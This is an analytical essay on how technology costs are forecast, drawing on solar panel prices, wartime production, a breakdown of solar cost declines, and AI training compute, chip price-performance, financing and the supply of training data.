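Technologies that improve quickly tend to be less predictable. Farmer and Lafond found that *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, but suggested that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

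### Checking the formula

A typical technology has only 15 or 20 data points, too few to tell whether its errors alone match the formula. Farmer and Lafond therefore put the errors for all technologies on the same scale by dividing each one by *K* · √(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*). The rescaled errors should follow the same distribution for every technology and every horizon, so researchers can pool a one-year error for beer with a fifteen-year error for transistors.

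They based each forecast on only the latest five yearly changes. Using so little data let them make 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. Since they also had to estimate *K* from those five changes, the pooled errors should follow Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution. With five changes, about 12% of errors should be more than twice the expected scale, compared with 5% under a normal distribution.

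The errors grew with the horizon in the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. The probable reason is that shocks in neighbouring years are related. Costs are often averages over a year, and averaging a random walk in this way makes its successive changes look correlated. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over:

*y*(*t*) − *y*(*t* − 1) = −*μ* + *v*(*t*) + *θ* · *v*(*t* − 1).

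With *θ* = 0.63, the errors matched the predictions at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, and the pooled errors followed the predicted distribution. In the earlier example, the typical error grows from a factor of 1.7 to 2.0.

They chose 0.63 because it made the errors the right size, so the match in size is expected. It is more impressive that a single value worked at so many horizons and also gave the right distribution. However, estimating *θ* directly from the individual cost records gave an average of only about 0.25, which the distribution test rejected. The higher value may compensate for something the model leaves out, such as occasional changes of slope.

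Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts starting from the latest cost were more accurate on average than forecasts from the fixed trend lines Nagy and colleagues had used, especially at short horizons. This favours treating unexpected changes in technology costs as lasting. The cost records were too short for the unit root tests that economists use, but forecasting accuracy is arguably the more useful test.

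Farmer and Lafond's forecasts also became more accurate as they used more years of data, up to 16, the longest window for which they report results. If slopes had changed often, adding older data would have made the forecasts less accurate. Some of the records had clear structural breaks, but these were not large or common enough to make the old slope useless.

### The solar forecast

Farmer and Lafond then applied the method to solar panels, using 33 years of price changes up to 2013. Panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity that year, down from about $1,910 in 1956 at 2013 prices. With *μ* = 0.10, *K* = 0.15 and *θ* = 0.63, the middle forecast for 2030 is about $0.15 per watt. The 95% range runs from $0.02 to a little over $1, and there is about a 5% chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as they did in 2013.

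Solar panel prices kept falling for years, then rose slightly in early 2021. Quartz reported that the cause was a sharp increase in the price of polysilicon, the main raw material. A rise like this is consistent with a continuing downward trend. With an average fall of 10% a year and noise of 15%, the model implies that prices should rise in about one year in four. *Clean technology cost projections* notes that many projections have remained too pessimistic, particularly for solar power and batteries.

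### Trend models against experts

The usual alternative to extrapolating a trend is to ask experts. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared the two approaches on energy technologies. In an expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for a range of possible future costs and how likely each is. Meng and colleagues collected elicitations from various past years, used Moore's and Wright's laws to generate forecasts as of past years, and scored both against costs in 2019. They could do this for six technologies.

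The models' ranges contained the actual costs more often, and their middle forecasts were closer to those costs. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies, together with social and market forces, had changed the whole energy sector. If so, something like a slope change occurred in those years, and a model that extends past rates would miss it.

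The six technologies also provide fewer than six independent tests, because the same policies and markets affected several of them at once. Laura Diaz Anadon, one of the researchers, warned in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* that the test covers one period and a set of correlated technologies.

Experts may have social reasons for caution. Gambhir told Quartz, in an interview about the results, that experts risk ridicule if they forecast an 80% fall in costs over ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast. Experts can also be too optimistic. Farmer and Lafond cite forecasts of US nuclear power costs that were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Experts seem to underestimate how much technologies differ in their rates of progress, which makes them too pessimistic about the fast ones and too optimistic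 about the slow ones.

Large computer models of the energy system have a similar record. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that most have overestimated the cost of renewable energy and underestimated how fast it would spread. When they used cost forecasts of Farmer and Lafond's kind instead, they estimated that a fast move to clean energy would be trillions of dollars cheaper than staying with fossil fuels, even before counting damage from climate change. A modeller's assumptions about cost trends can therefore reverse the policy conclusion.

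Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart is not safe for every quantity. In the same paper as their cost forecast, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050. In late 2026, solar supplies far less than 20% of the world's energy. Cost can keep falling by a constant percentage for a very long time, but a market share cannot exceed 100%, and its growth usually slows well before that.

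Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of models of technologies' cost and performance from Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (August 2026), Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues from the same group fitted S-shaped curves to the spread of 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones. Forecasts made when a technology had reached only 5% of its eventual spread were typically accurate to within a factor of two, even decades ahead.

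The middle forecast for solar power in 2050 is about 85 petawatt-hours a year, similar to all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 90% range runs from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours, a factor of 16, but the middle forecast is still above the most aggressive official scenarios.

Wright's law also leaves more to the modeller's judgement than its formula suggests. For plants that make hydrogen from water, the modeller has to decide whose production counts as experience, including whether European companies learn from a plant built by a company in China. The modeller also has to decide whether the costs of the core equipment and of installation fall together. *The structure of technological learning* examines this technology and finds that different defensible choices lead to materially different cost forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

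### Jumps within steady trends

A steady trend over decades could consist of many small gains or a few large ones. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) investigated this in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, using 1.74 million product records from two distributors of electronic components. They looked at technical properties, such as the clock speed of memory chips, rather than cost.

For each property, they took the value that only the best 1% of a year's new products reached, and defined the frontier as the best such value so far. They counted a rise of more than 26% from one usable year to the next as an advance. They studied 29 properties in detail, and 78% of the episodes of advance lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, the first year supplied 79% of the total gain on average, compared with 33% if progress had been perfectly steady.

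The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. A property that improved by 20% every year would never register an advance, and each window begins with a large gain by design. The frontier also can't fall, so random variation in the yearly figures shows up as flat stretches and sudden steps. Even allowing for this, 79% is far above 33%, so progress in these components probably does come in bursts.

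This pattern is compatible with smooth long-run trends, because a burst in one property of one kind of component has little effect on an average over many products, and a decade has room for several bursts. But a large gain in a single year is weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, since in this data a much smaller gain usually followed.

M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the bursts. For 204 properties, they compared forecasts based only on the frontier's history with forecasts that also used 20 other indicators, including the mix of products on sale and competition between manufacturers. The extra indicators did not improve the forecasts. They did not include prices, sales or customers' needs, so the timing of advances may still be predictable from other data.

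### Do the databases contain only successes?

The most serious objection to this evidence is that researchers tend to collect data on technologies that succeeded. If a product fails after four years, nobody compiles a long record of its price. A forecaster who relies on such records will be too confident that improvement will continue.

Nagy and colleagues included all the data they could find that covered at least ten years without gaps. Lafond and colleagues say that their technologies are not a representative sample, because the database draws on experience curves that others had already published. A large share of the technologies are chemicals from a single book published in 1972.

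Farmer and Lafond also filtered their data by outcome. They started with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, among them crude oil, corn, petrol and nuclear electricity. The filter used each technology's whole record, including the years the hindcasts were meant to predict. It could therefore exclude a technology that improved at first and then got worse, even though a forecaster at the time would have had no way to exclude it. M'Hamdi and Jeong similarly required a minimum amount of change. In both studies, about a fifth of the candidates failed the requirement.

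Slow and failed technologies are missing from the databases, which makes them a poor guide to how fast a typical new technology will improve. The omission affects the error formula less, because the formula uses each technology's own slope and doesn't assume that costs fall. For nuclear power, where costs in the data rose by about 14% a year, it would have forecast further rises. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results changed little when they removed some of the data.

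However, Farmer and Lafond's method may be less reliable at long horizons. More than 11 years ahead, progress was somewhat slower than the method predicted, even though they had already removed the technologies that failed to improve. Including those technologies could make the shortfall larger. In the energy comparison, though, progress was faster than forecast, so a forecaster cannot correct for the bias simply by always expecting a slowdown.

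A sample full of successful technologies could also have helped the models beat the experts. When every method overestimates costs, the one with the lowest forecasts tends to be the most accurate. Nuclear power suggests that this selection effect is not the whole explanation, because experts were too optimistic about its costs for decades, and a simple extrapolation of the rising costs would have been more accurate.

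Trend forecasts are therefore most trustworthy for technologies with long records and least trustworthy for new ones, because every technology in the databases had a long record. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a possible remedy from Sievert and others, who ask experts the easier question of how complex a technology is and how much each installation needs customising. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for technologies with similar ratings. The resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs for solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power. Companies went on to build all three on a commercial scale, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a technology that failed.

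## Wartime production and solar panels as tests of what causes cost decline

Moore's law and Wright's law forecast costs about equally well, so their forecasting records cannot show whether a government that wants cheap solar panels should buy them early or wait. To find out, researchers have studied US arms production during the Second World War and engineering data on what made solar panels cheaper.

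### Why steady growth hides the cause

Suppose both causes operate. Cumulative production *x* lowers costs as in Wright's law, and costs also fall at a rate *h* for reasons unrelated to how much anyone has made of the product:

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) · [*x*(*t*) / *x*(0)]^(−*w*) · e^(−*ht*).

If cumulative production grows steadily, so that *x*(*t*) = *x*(0) · e^(*rt*), this becomes

*c*(*t*) = *c*(0) · e^(−(*h* + *wr*)*t*).

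Costs fall exponentially at the rate *h* + *wr*, where *h* is the rate of progress unrelated to production, *w* is the strength of production's effect on costs, and *r* is the growth rate of production. Only the sum can be estimated from past data. Sahal's 1979 result is the special case in which *h* is zero. For solar panels, *r* was 0.318 and the sum was 0.121. Three explanations fit these figures equally well: *w* = 0.38 with no outside progress, *h* = 0.121 with no effect of production, and an even split with *w* = 0.19 and *h* = 0.061. But if everyone stopped making panels, costs would stop falling under the first, keep falling by 11% a year under the second, and keep falling by 6% a year under the third.

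Ups and downs in annual production help little, because the cumulative total smooths them out. (AI data have the same problem, because computing power, data and research effort have all grown together.)

### Which way the estimates err

Most studies of learning assume that *h* is zero and attribute the whole fall in costs to experience, meaning cumulative production. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Perils of the Learning Model For Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, worked out the resulting error. In his model prices fall as fast as costs, at the rate *h* + *wr*. Sales grow at a rate *z* for reasons unrelated to price, such as rising incomes, and by a further *ε* percent for each 1% fall in price. Dividing the rate of price decline by the growth of production gives the learning coefficient that a researcher would measure:

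measured *w* = (*h* + *w* · *z*) / (*ε* · *h* + *z*).

If *z* = 4% a year, *h* = 1%, *ε* = 1 and experience has no effect, prices fall by 1% a year and sales grow by 5%, so the measured coefficient is 0.2. The researcher would report that each doubling of production cuts costs by 13%. If the true coefficient is instead 0.25, the measured one is 0.4, and a true saving of 16% per doubling is measured as 24%.

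The measured value minus the true one is *h* · (1 − *εw*) / (*εh* + *z*). The difference is positive whenever there is some outside progress and *εw* is below 1, which for *w* = 0.25 means any *ε* below 4. So the usual estimates are probably too high. In this model the error comes entirely from ignoring outside progress, so if *h* were zero, the estimate would be right however strongly buyers responded to lower prices.

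Adding a time trend to the regression makes the estimates very unstable when the data are smooth. Nordhaus estimated a learning coefficient of 0.28 for the whole US non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007. When he added a time trend, the estimate rose to 2.15, which would imply that each doubling of output cut costs by 77%. He then estimated the coefficient both ways for 34 industries, and the two sets of estimates were almost uncorrelated (0.009).

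Errors like these matter for climate policy because computer models that calculate the cheapest mix of energy sources will be biased towards the technologies with the most exaggerated learning rates.

### What the war changed

If a factory makes 100 trucks a month for ten months and then 10 a month for the next ten, its cumulative production rises by only 10% in the second period. Costs would keep falling at the old rate if time drives the decline, but would almost stop falling if experience, measured by cumulative production, does.

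Such a drop separates the causes only if it was not itself caused by costs. If orders collapsed because a product had become expensive, the data would again mix the effect of production on cost with the effect of cost on production.

In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) argue that US military production changed abruptly and for reasons largely unrelated to cost. Defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the armed forces decided what to order based on events on the battlefield. In 1940 the government's criteria for placing contracts included price. By March 1942 the only criteria were speed of delivery, saving the best factories for the products that were hardest to make, and choosing firms that needed the least new machinery. Orders for many products then levelled off or fell before the war ended.

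Demand was not completely independent of cost. Efficient firms could hope for repeat orders, and the armed forces may have preferred the cheaper of two similar planes. But most manufacturers were near full capacity, which limited the government's freedom to choose the cheapest.

The study combines three sets of data:

- monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or plants, mostly aircraft, with some ships and Ford vehicles
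- an early and a late cost for 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the US National Archives
- monthly indices of contract prices for branches of the War Department.

Ford's monthly output of M-20 armoured cars reached 400 in September 1943, four months after production began, and had dropped sharply by the following spring. The labour needed per car kept falling anyway, which suggests that the monthly rate of output did not cause the decline in labour.

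### How much experience contributed

The main regression uses changes from one observation to the next:

change in log cost = −*h* − *w* · (change in log *x*) + error.

In the labour data, cumulative production grew by 20.1% a month on a logarithmic scale, and the estimate of *w* was 0.217. Labour hours fell by an average of 6.6% a month. Experience accounts for 0.217 × 20.1 = 4.4 percentage points of that fall, and the time trend accounts for the other 2.2.

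| Data | *w* if time is ignored | *w* with a time trend | Share of fall due to experience | Share due to time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.25 | 0.22 | 67% | 33% |
| Costs of 523 products | 0.10 | 0.06 | 40% | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.19 | 0.11 | 46% | 54% |

Leaving out the time trend raises the estimate in every row, as Nordhaus predicted, and nearly doubles it in the last two. But adding the trend no longer makes the estimates erratic. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions".

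The contract prices are the weakest evidence. Time and experience still had a correlation of 0.86 in that data, and when Lafond and colleagues gave each branch its own time trend, the effect of experience disappeared, though with a large margin of error. The labour result held under the same check. The product cost results depend on guesses about how much of each product the country had made before the war. For aircraft, the guess was a fifth of wartime output. Different guesses often increased the share of the cost decline due to time, but plausible ones did not raise it above about 70%.

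Neither label in the table identifies a mechanism. "Experience" covers anything that grew along with a product's own output, including new machinery, research and workers' skill. Thompson's earlier work on Liberty ships, which were standard wartime cargo vessels, found that extra capital explained much of what others had called learning. "Time" covers everything that affected all products alike. The trend of 2.2% a month is far faster than normal productivity growth, so the war probably caused some of it too.

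### Do the wartime results apply in peacetime?

The finding that an experience effect exists probably generalizes better than the estimate of its share of the total decline, because that share depends on how fast cumulative production grows. For new wartime products, cumulative production started near zero and doubled every few months. If it had grown by 5% a month instead of 20% in the labour data, with the same *w* and *h*, experience would have accounted for a third of the decline instead of two-thirds. The share could be even smaller for a mature product, whose cumulative production takes years to double.

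Wartime factories also mass-produced fixed designs. Boeing froze the basic design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of an eventual 6,981. Solar panels and computer chips go through many designs, and some experience with one may be useless for the next.

Incentives in wartime also differed from those in peacetime. The government could renegotiate contracts to match a firm's actual costs, so firms had limited reason to cut costs. Peacetime competition might make experience more valuable. On the other hand, wartime managers had the added motivation of winning the war, and I don't know which effect is larger.

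The effect also varied a lot between products, so the average is a poor guide to what a subsidy would do for any particular technology. Lafond and colleagues recommend checking that technology's own history first.

### Taking apart the cost of a solar panel

There has been no comparable natural experiment for solar panels. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, instead used engineering knowledge to trace the fall in cost to physical changes. In simplified form, their model is

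cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per panel × yield),

where yield is the share of production that isn't faulty. Plant costs are labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment, and doubling the size of a factory cuts them by 17% per panel.

The model uses data for 1980, 2001 and 2012, when panels cost $29.07, $4.08 and $1.08 per watt in 2015 dollars. From 1980 to 2012, the share of sunlight that panels converted into electricity rose from 8% to 15.2%, silicon wafers became less than half as thick, and a typical factory's annual output grew from 1 megawatt of panels to 1,000.

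It is hard to divide the credit for a cost decline when several things improve at once. Suppose a product needs 10 units of a material at $5 each, and later needs 5 units at $1 each, so the cost falls by $45. Halving the quantity alone would have saved $25 and the lower price alone $40, which adds up to $65. Kavlak and colleagues divide the $45 in proportion to the logarithm of the factor by which each fell. This attributes $13.55 (45 × ln 2 / ln 10) to the lower quantity and $31.45 to the lower price.

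| Physical change | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel efficiency | 24% | 12% | research |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | half research, half scale |
| Price of silicon | 18% | 3% | other, then scale |
| Silicon used | 15% | 8% | research |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | research |
| Factory size | 8% | 36% | scale |
| Yield | 7% | 7% | learning by doing |
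| Remaining plant costs | −5% | 4% | other |

No single change dominated the first period, and the leading cause was different in the second. Kavlak and colleagues suggest that this variety of causes may explain why costs fell so steadily.

Using only three dates does hide shocks. The price of silicon surged between 2005 and 2008, when demand from panel makers exceeded supply, but it had come back down by 2012, so the table does not show the surge.

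### Research, scale and learning

The last column of the table is a matter of judgement. Kavlak and colleagues count a change as research if it needed a laboratory or an experimental production line, and as learning by doing if it came in small steps from routine manufacturing. On this basis, research caused 59% of the fall in solar panel costs from 1980 to 2012, economies of scale 22% and learning by doing 7%. Most of the rest came from cheap silicon that the computer chip industry had rejected.

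The rows, added up by period, show that research accounts for about 61% of the fall in solar panel costs before 2001 and 43% afterwards, while scale's share rises from 19% to 47%.

The overall shares mostly describe the early years, because they are measured in dollars and 89% of the dollar savings came before 2001. The percentage declines in cost were much closer, at 86% before 2001 and 74% afterwards. Weighting the periods by their logarithmic declines, which suits a trend measured in percent a year, puts research's share at about 54% and scale's at 30%.

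Other reasonable classifications also give different shares. If half of the savings from larger wafers and lower silicon use are attributed to routine manufacturing, learning's share of the cost decline rises to about 20%. Across the alternatives that Kavlak and colleagues consider, the share for research ranges from roughly 35% to 70%.

The engineering model also involves choices. An earlier study by Nemet attributed 46% of the 1980–2001 cost decline to factory size, compared with 8% here, partly because he assumed that a bigger factory lowers all costs, including materials.

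A learning share of 7% need not contradict the wartime finding that experience explained about half of the fall in costs, because "experience" there included every effect of making more of a product. A growing solar market also paid for bigger factories and company laboratories. If companies did half the research, scale, learning and private research together account for about 60% of the fall in solar costs. Kavlak and colleagues credit this 60% to policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity. But the share of research done by companies is a rough guess based on spending, and the total would be about 30% if private research achieved nothing. Some of this progress might also have happened without the policies.

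The war study can at least estimate the effect of extra production, because the war, rather than falling costs, caused the increase. The solar study identifies which changes saved money, but it can't show which of them would have happened in a smaller market. In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, Green (2019) makes the related objection that the solar study's method overlooks chance interactions between people and events, without which solar panels would probably still be expensive.

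The engineering approach is more useful for judging how long a trend can last. Yield had reached 95% by 2012, so eliminating every faulty panel would have cut costs by only another 5%. Making factories ten times larger again would have cut them by about 16%, much less than the previous increase in size had. Raising efficiency by a quarter, from 15.2% to 19%, would have saved 20%. A forecaster who extends a learning curve assumes that improvements like these will continue, but doesn't have to identify them.

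## Direct measurements of chips, spending and data

Kavlak and colleagues could trace the fall in solar costs to physical changes because they knew what goes into a panel. Training compute is easier to break down, because it is the number of chips multiplied by their speed and the length of the training run, all of which people can measure. Most of the figures come from one group, Epoch AI, so they are less independent of each other than they look.

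### Splitting the growth of training compute

The number of operations in a training run is

compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × running time × utilisation,

where utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch AI fitted growth trends to everything except utilisation for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew by 1.69× a year, running time by 1.53× and speed per chip by 1.41×. Multiplied together, these give 3.6×, a bit less than the 4.2× measured directly, because some models lack a figure for one factor or another. On a logarithmic scale, extra chips supplied about 40% of the growth, longer runs 33% and faster chips 27%.

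The measured trend also depends on which models are included. Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two unusual Go-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games. Including these two makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, which creates an apparent structural break.

To bring in money, replace the number and speed of the chips with what they cost and what a dollar buys:

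compute = value of the chips × price-performance × running time × utilisation.

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold, the other factors combined must grow by 4.5 / 1.4, or about 3.2-fold. If runs also get 1.4 times longer each year and utilisation stays the same, the value of the chips has to grow 2.3-fold a year. If only price-performance kept growing, a tenfold increase in compute would take almost seven years instead of a year and a half.

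The latest measurements are close to this example. Epoch AI puts growth in compute at 5× a year and growth in price-performance at 1.49×, which leaves about 3.4× for everything else. It estimates that training costs, which rise with both more chips and longer runs, grow 3.5× a year.

Most of the growth therefore comes from spending, which is less dependable than the decades-long improvement in chip performance per dollar. Spending can grow more than threefold a year only while revenue, lending and electricity supply keep up, and any of these could fall behind within a year or two.

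A company can also train a bigger model by taking chips from other work. According to Epoch AI, AI's power use is split roughly equally between training, experiments and serving users. Moving everything to training would triple training compute, but this could happen only once, so it would be a level shift.

### How long a training run should last

A developer that starts a run early gets more running time but has to use older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate *g*, a run of length *L* that must end on a given date achieves effective compute proportional to *L* · e^(−*gL*). This is largest when *L* = 1/*g*.

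Epoch AI assumes that methods improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×. Then *g* = ln(3 × 1.35) = 1.40, and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Training runs for the largest language models have lengthened by about 1.4× a year since 2020 and would reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If methods and data together improve tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the best length is 4.6 months.

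If runs stopped getting longer and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5× to about 3.6× a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, but then even more of the growth would depend on spending.

### What happened to clock speeds

One trend in chips that stopped is the rapid rise in clock speed, the number of basic steps a processor takes per second. Intel's fastest processors ran at 33 megahertz in 1990 and 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, a rise of about 40% a year. If that rate had continued, they would now run at over 6,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors run at about 6.

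Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM explained in 1974 why smaller transistors could run faster without overheating. A transistor's power use is roughly *C* · *V*² · *f*, where *C* is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock speed. Making a transistor 0.7 times as wide and long multiplies *C* and *V* by 0.7 and allows *f* to rise by a factor of 1.4. Each transistor then uses half the power and takes up half the area, so the heat per square millimetre stays the same.

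By the mid-2000s engineers could no longer lower the voltage much, because transistors leak too much current at very low voltages. With *V* fixed, a smaller transistor running 1.4 times faster uses as much power as before in half the area, which doubles the heat per square millimetre. Chipmakers stopped raising clock speeds and put several processors on each chip instead.

Transistor counts kept growing. A 2004 Pentium 4 had 125 million transistors. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion, though its clock runs at about half the speed. The transistor count therefore doubled every 1.9 years. Part of the gain came from making the chip about seven times larger, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every 2.8 years.

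"Computers get faster" described several trends that had moved together for decades, and a chart of clock speeds alone would not have shown that they could diverge. After 2005, programs that needed a single fast processor gained much less from new hardware. AI training continued to benefit because it consists mostly of calculations that thousands of small processors can do at the same time.

### How fast AI chips get cheaper

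Epoch AI divides the computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, this measure rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%.

The gains came in bursts. Computing power per dollar rose at only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The H100's computing power per dollar improved by only about 25% in three years, mostly because its price fell. At the end of 2025, a GB300, which is a Blackwell chip, gave 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as an H100. Anyone who checked the trend in mid-2024 could easily have concluded that it had stalled.

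A longer comparison gives the same rate. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 but performs about 200 times as well. Its performance per dollar is therefore 37 times higher, an improvement of 49% a year over nine years.

But the rate depends on what counts as an operation. Chips can store numbers in different formats, and an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. Epoch AI's measure multiplies operations by the number of bits, so switching to 8-bit numbers doesn't change it. Estimates of training compute usually count operations whatever their format. A switch from 16 to 8 bits spread over five years would add about 15% a year to the growth they show, and developers can make only a few such switches before the numbers become too imprecise. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar*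 (2025) uses 32-bit performance, so its chart misses gains from the shorter formats common in AI.

Small differences in the growth rate compound. Over ten years, chips become 20 times better value if growth is 1.35× a year, the figure used in the calculation of run lengths, and 54 times better if it is 1.49×.

Prices are also hard to measure. Epoch AI uses what Google pays its manufacturing partners for the TPU v6e, but what Nvidia charges its customers for the GB300. On those prices, the TPU appears to offer 2.5 times the value of the GB300, but someone who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips. The hourly rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so a dollar bought 23% less time on a given chip. A shortage can therefore raise a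 developer's costs even while the long-run trend in chip prices is still downward.

### Who pays

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it uses, which Epoch AI converted into the equivalent number of H100 chips.

| End of year | Power capacity | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 gigawatts | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 gigawatts | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 gigawatts | 1.7 million |

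Electrical power roughly tripled each year, and because chips also became more efficient, computing power grew about 4× a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on compute in 2025, and its president testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's spending on compute rose from $433 million in 2023 to almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

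*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. The totals mix two accounting methods, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share. OpenAI accounted for a little over $40 billion of the August total, less than its planned compute bill for the year, so it still needed outside money to pay for its growth.

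The cloud companies that own most of the chips face similar financial pressure. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing by about 70% a year, and their cash from operations by 23%. Epoch AI calculated that spending would overtake operating cash around the third quarter of 2026. All five companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its lifetime, but they would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to cover the difference. FactSet (2026) expected capital spending above $690 billion in the 2026 fiscal year and found the companies already turning to debt, share sales and leasing.

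Borrowing can keep the trend going for some time. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips. Broadcom, which helps make them, promised to cover most of any losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of that $30 billion and 8.5% on the remaining $4.5 billion.

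Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The evidence for this is good for 2026 but weaker for a downturn, because the guarantees come from Broadcom and Google, which both sell to the AI industry. A fall in demand could hurt them at the same time as the borrowers.

### How much text is there?

Developers can buy more chips, but the amount of text on the internet is limited. The first version of *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, would run out before 2026. The 2024 revision predicted that all public human text would run out between 2026 and 2032, with a median of 2028. By then, other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than hand-picked collections.

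The estimate starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. A typical page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about four bytes, so

250 billion × 7,000 / 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Simulating the uncertainty in each figure gives a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. The index size is the least reliable figure, because it appears not to have grown in a decade even though people publish new pages every day.

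Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers can use only 10% to 40% of this text for training after removing duplicates. But training on the same text several times can be worth three to five times as much as training on it once. With 20% usable and a fourfold gain from repetition, 510 trillion tokens become an effective stock of about 400 trillion. The largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion in 4.2 years.

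Demand for text is growing so fast that the date when developers run out is less uncertain than the size of the stock. Four times as much text would last only 19 months longer. Developers would run out sooner if they trained small models on unusually large amounts of text, as many do to make the models cheaper to run.

Leading companies no longer publish the size of their training sets, so outsiders can check the forecast only indirectly. The forecast implies that text runs out when a training run reaches about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used 5 × 10²⁶, according to Epoch AI. If the largest runs grow 5× a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, they will be a hundred times larger by mid-2028, so the forecast is roughly on schedule.

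Whether running out of data will matter depends on the substitutes. Developers already use synthetic data, meaning text that AI models write. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* roughly estimated how much compute this would take. Letting a model reason step by step uses about ten times the compute and improves its answers about as much as ten times the training compute would. A developer could train a larger model on such answers, and generating them would take about as much compute as the training itself. Total compute would double, which takes about five months at recent growth rates. The method works best in subjects like mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than producing one. Elsewhere, models trained on unchecked AI text may get worse.

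Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score them rather than more web pages. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without this kind of training. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, doubts that reasoning training can replace text, citing signs that it may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. If that is right, a shortage of text would eventually hold back both pretraining and reasoning training. It has not stopped progress in pretraining so far, as OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since February 2026 than before.

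### How long can compute keep growing?

In August 2024, Epoch AI also estimated the largest training run that each physical limit would allow by 2030. The last column compares its estimates with Grok 4.

| Limit | Operations in largest run | Multiple of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 40 to 4,000 |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 200 to 10,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 120 to 400,000 |
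| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² | 6,000 to 200,000 |

Latency is the delay as signals pass through a model one layer after another, and adding chips cannot remove it. The data row includes images, video and audio. Taking all the limits together, Epoch AI judged that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would likely be feasible by 2030 and expected power to be the first obstacle.

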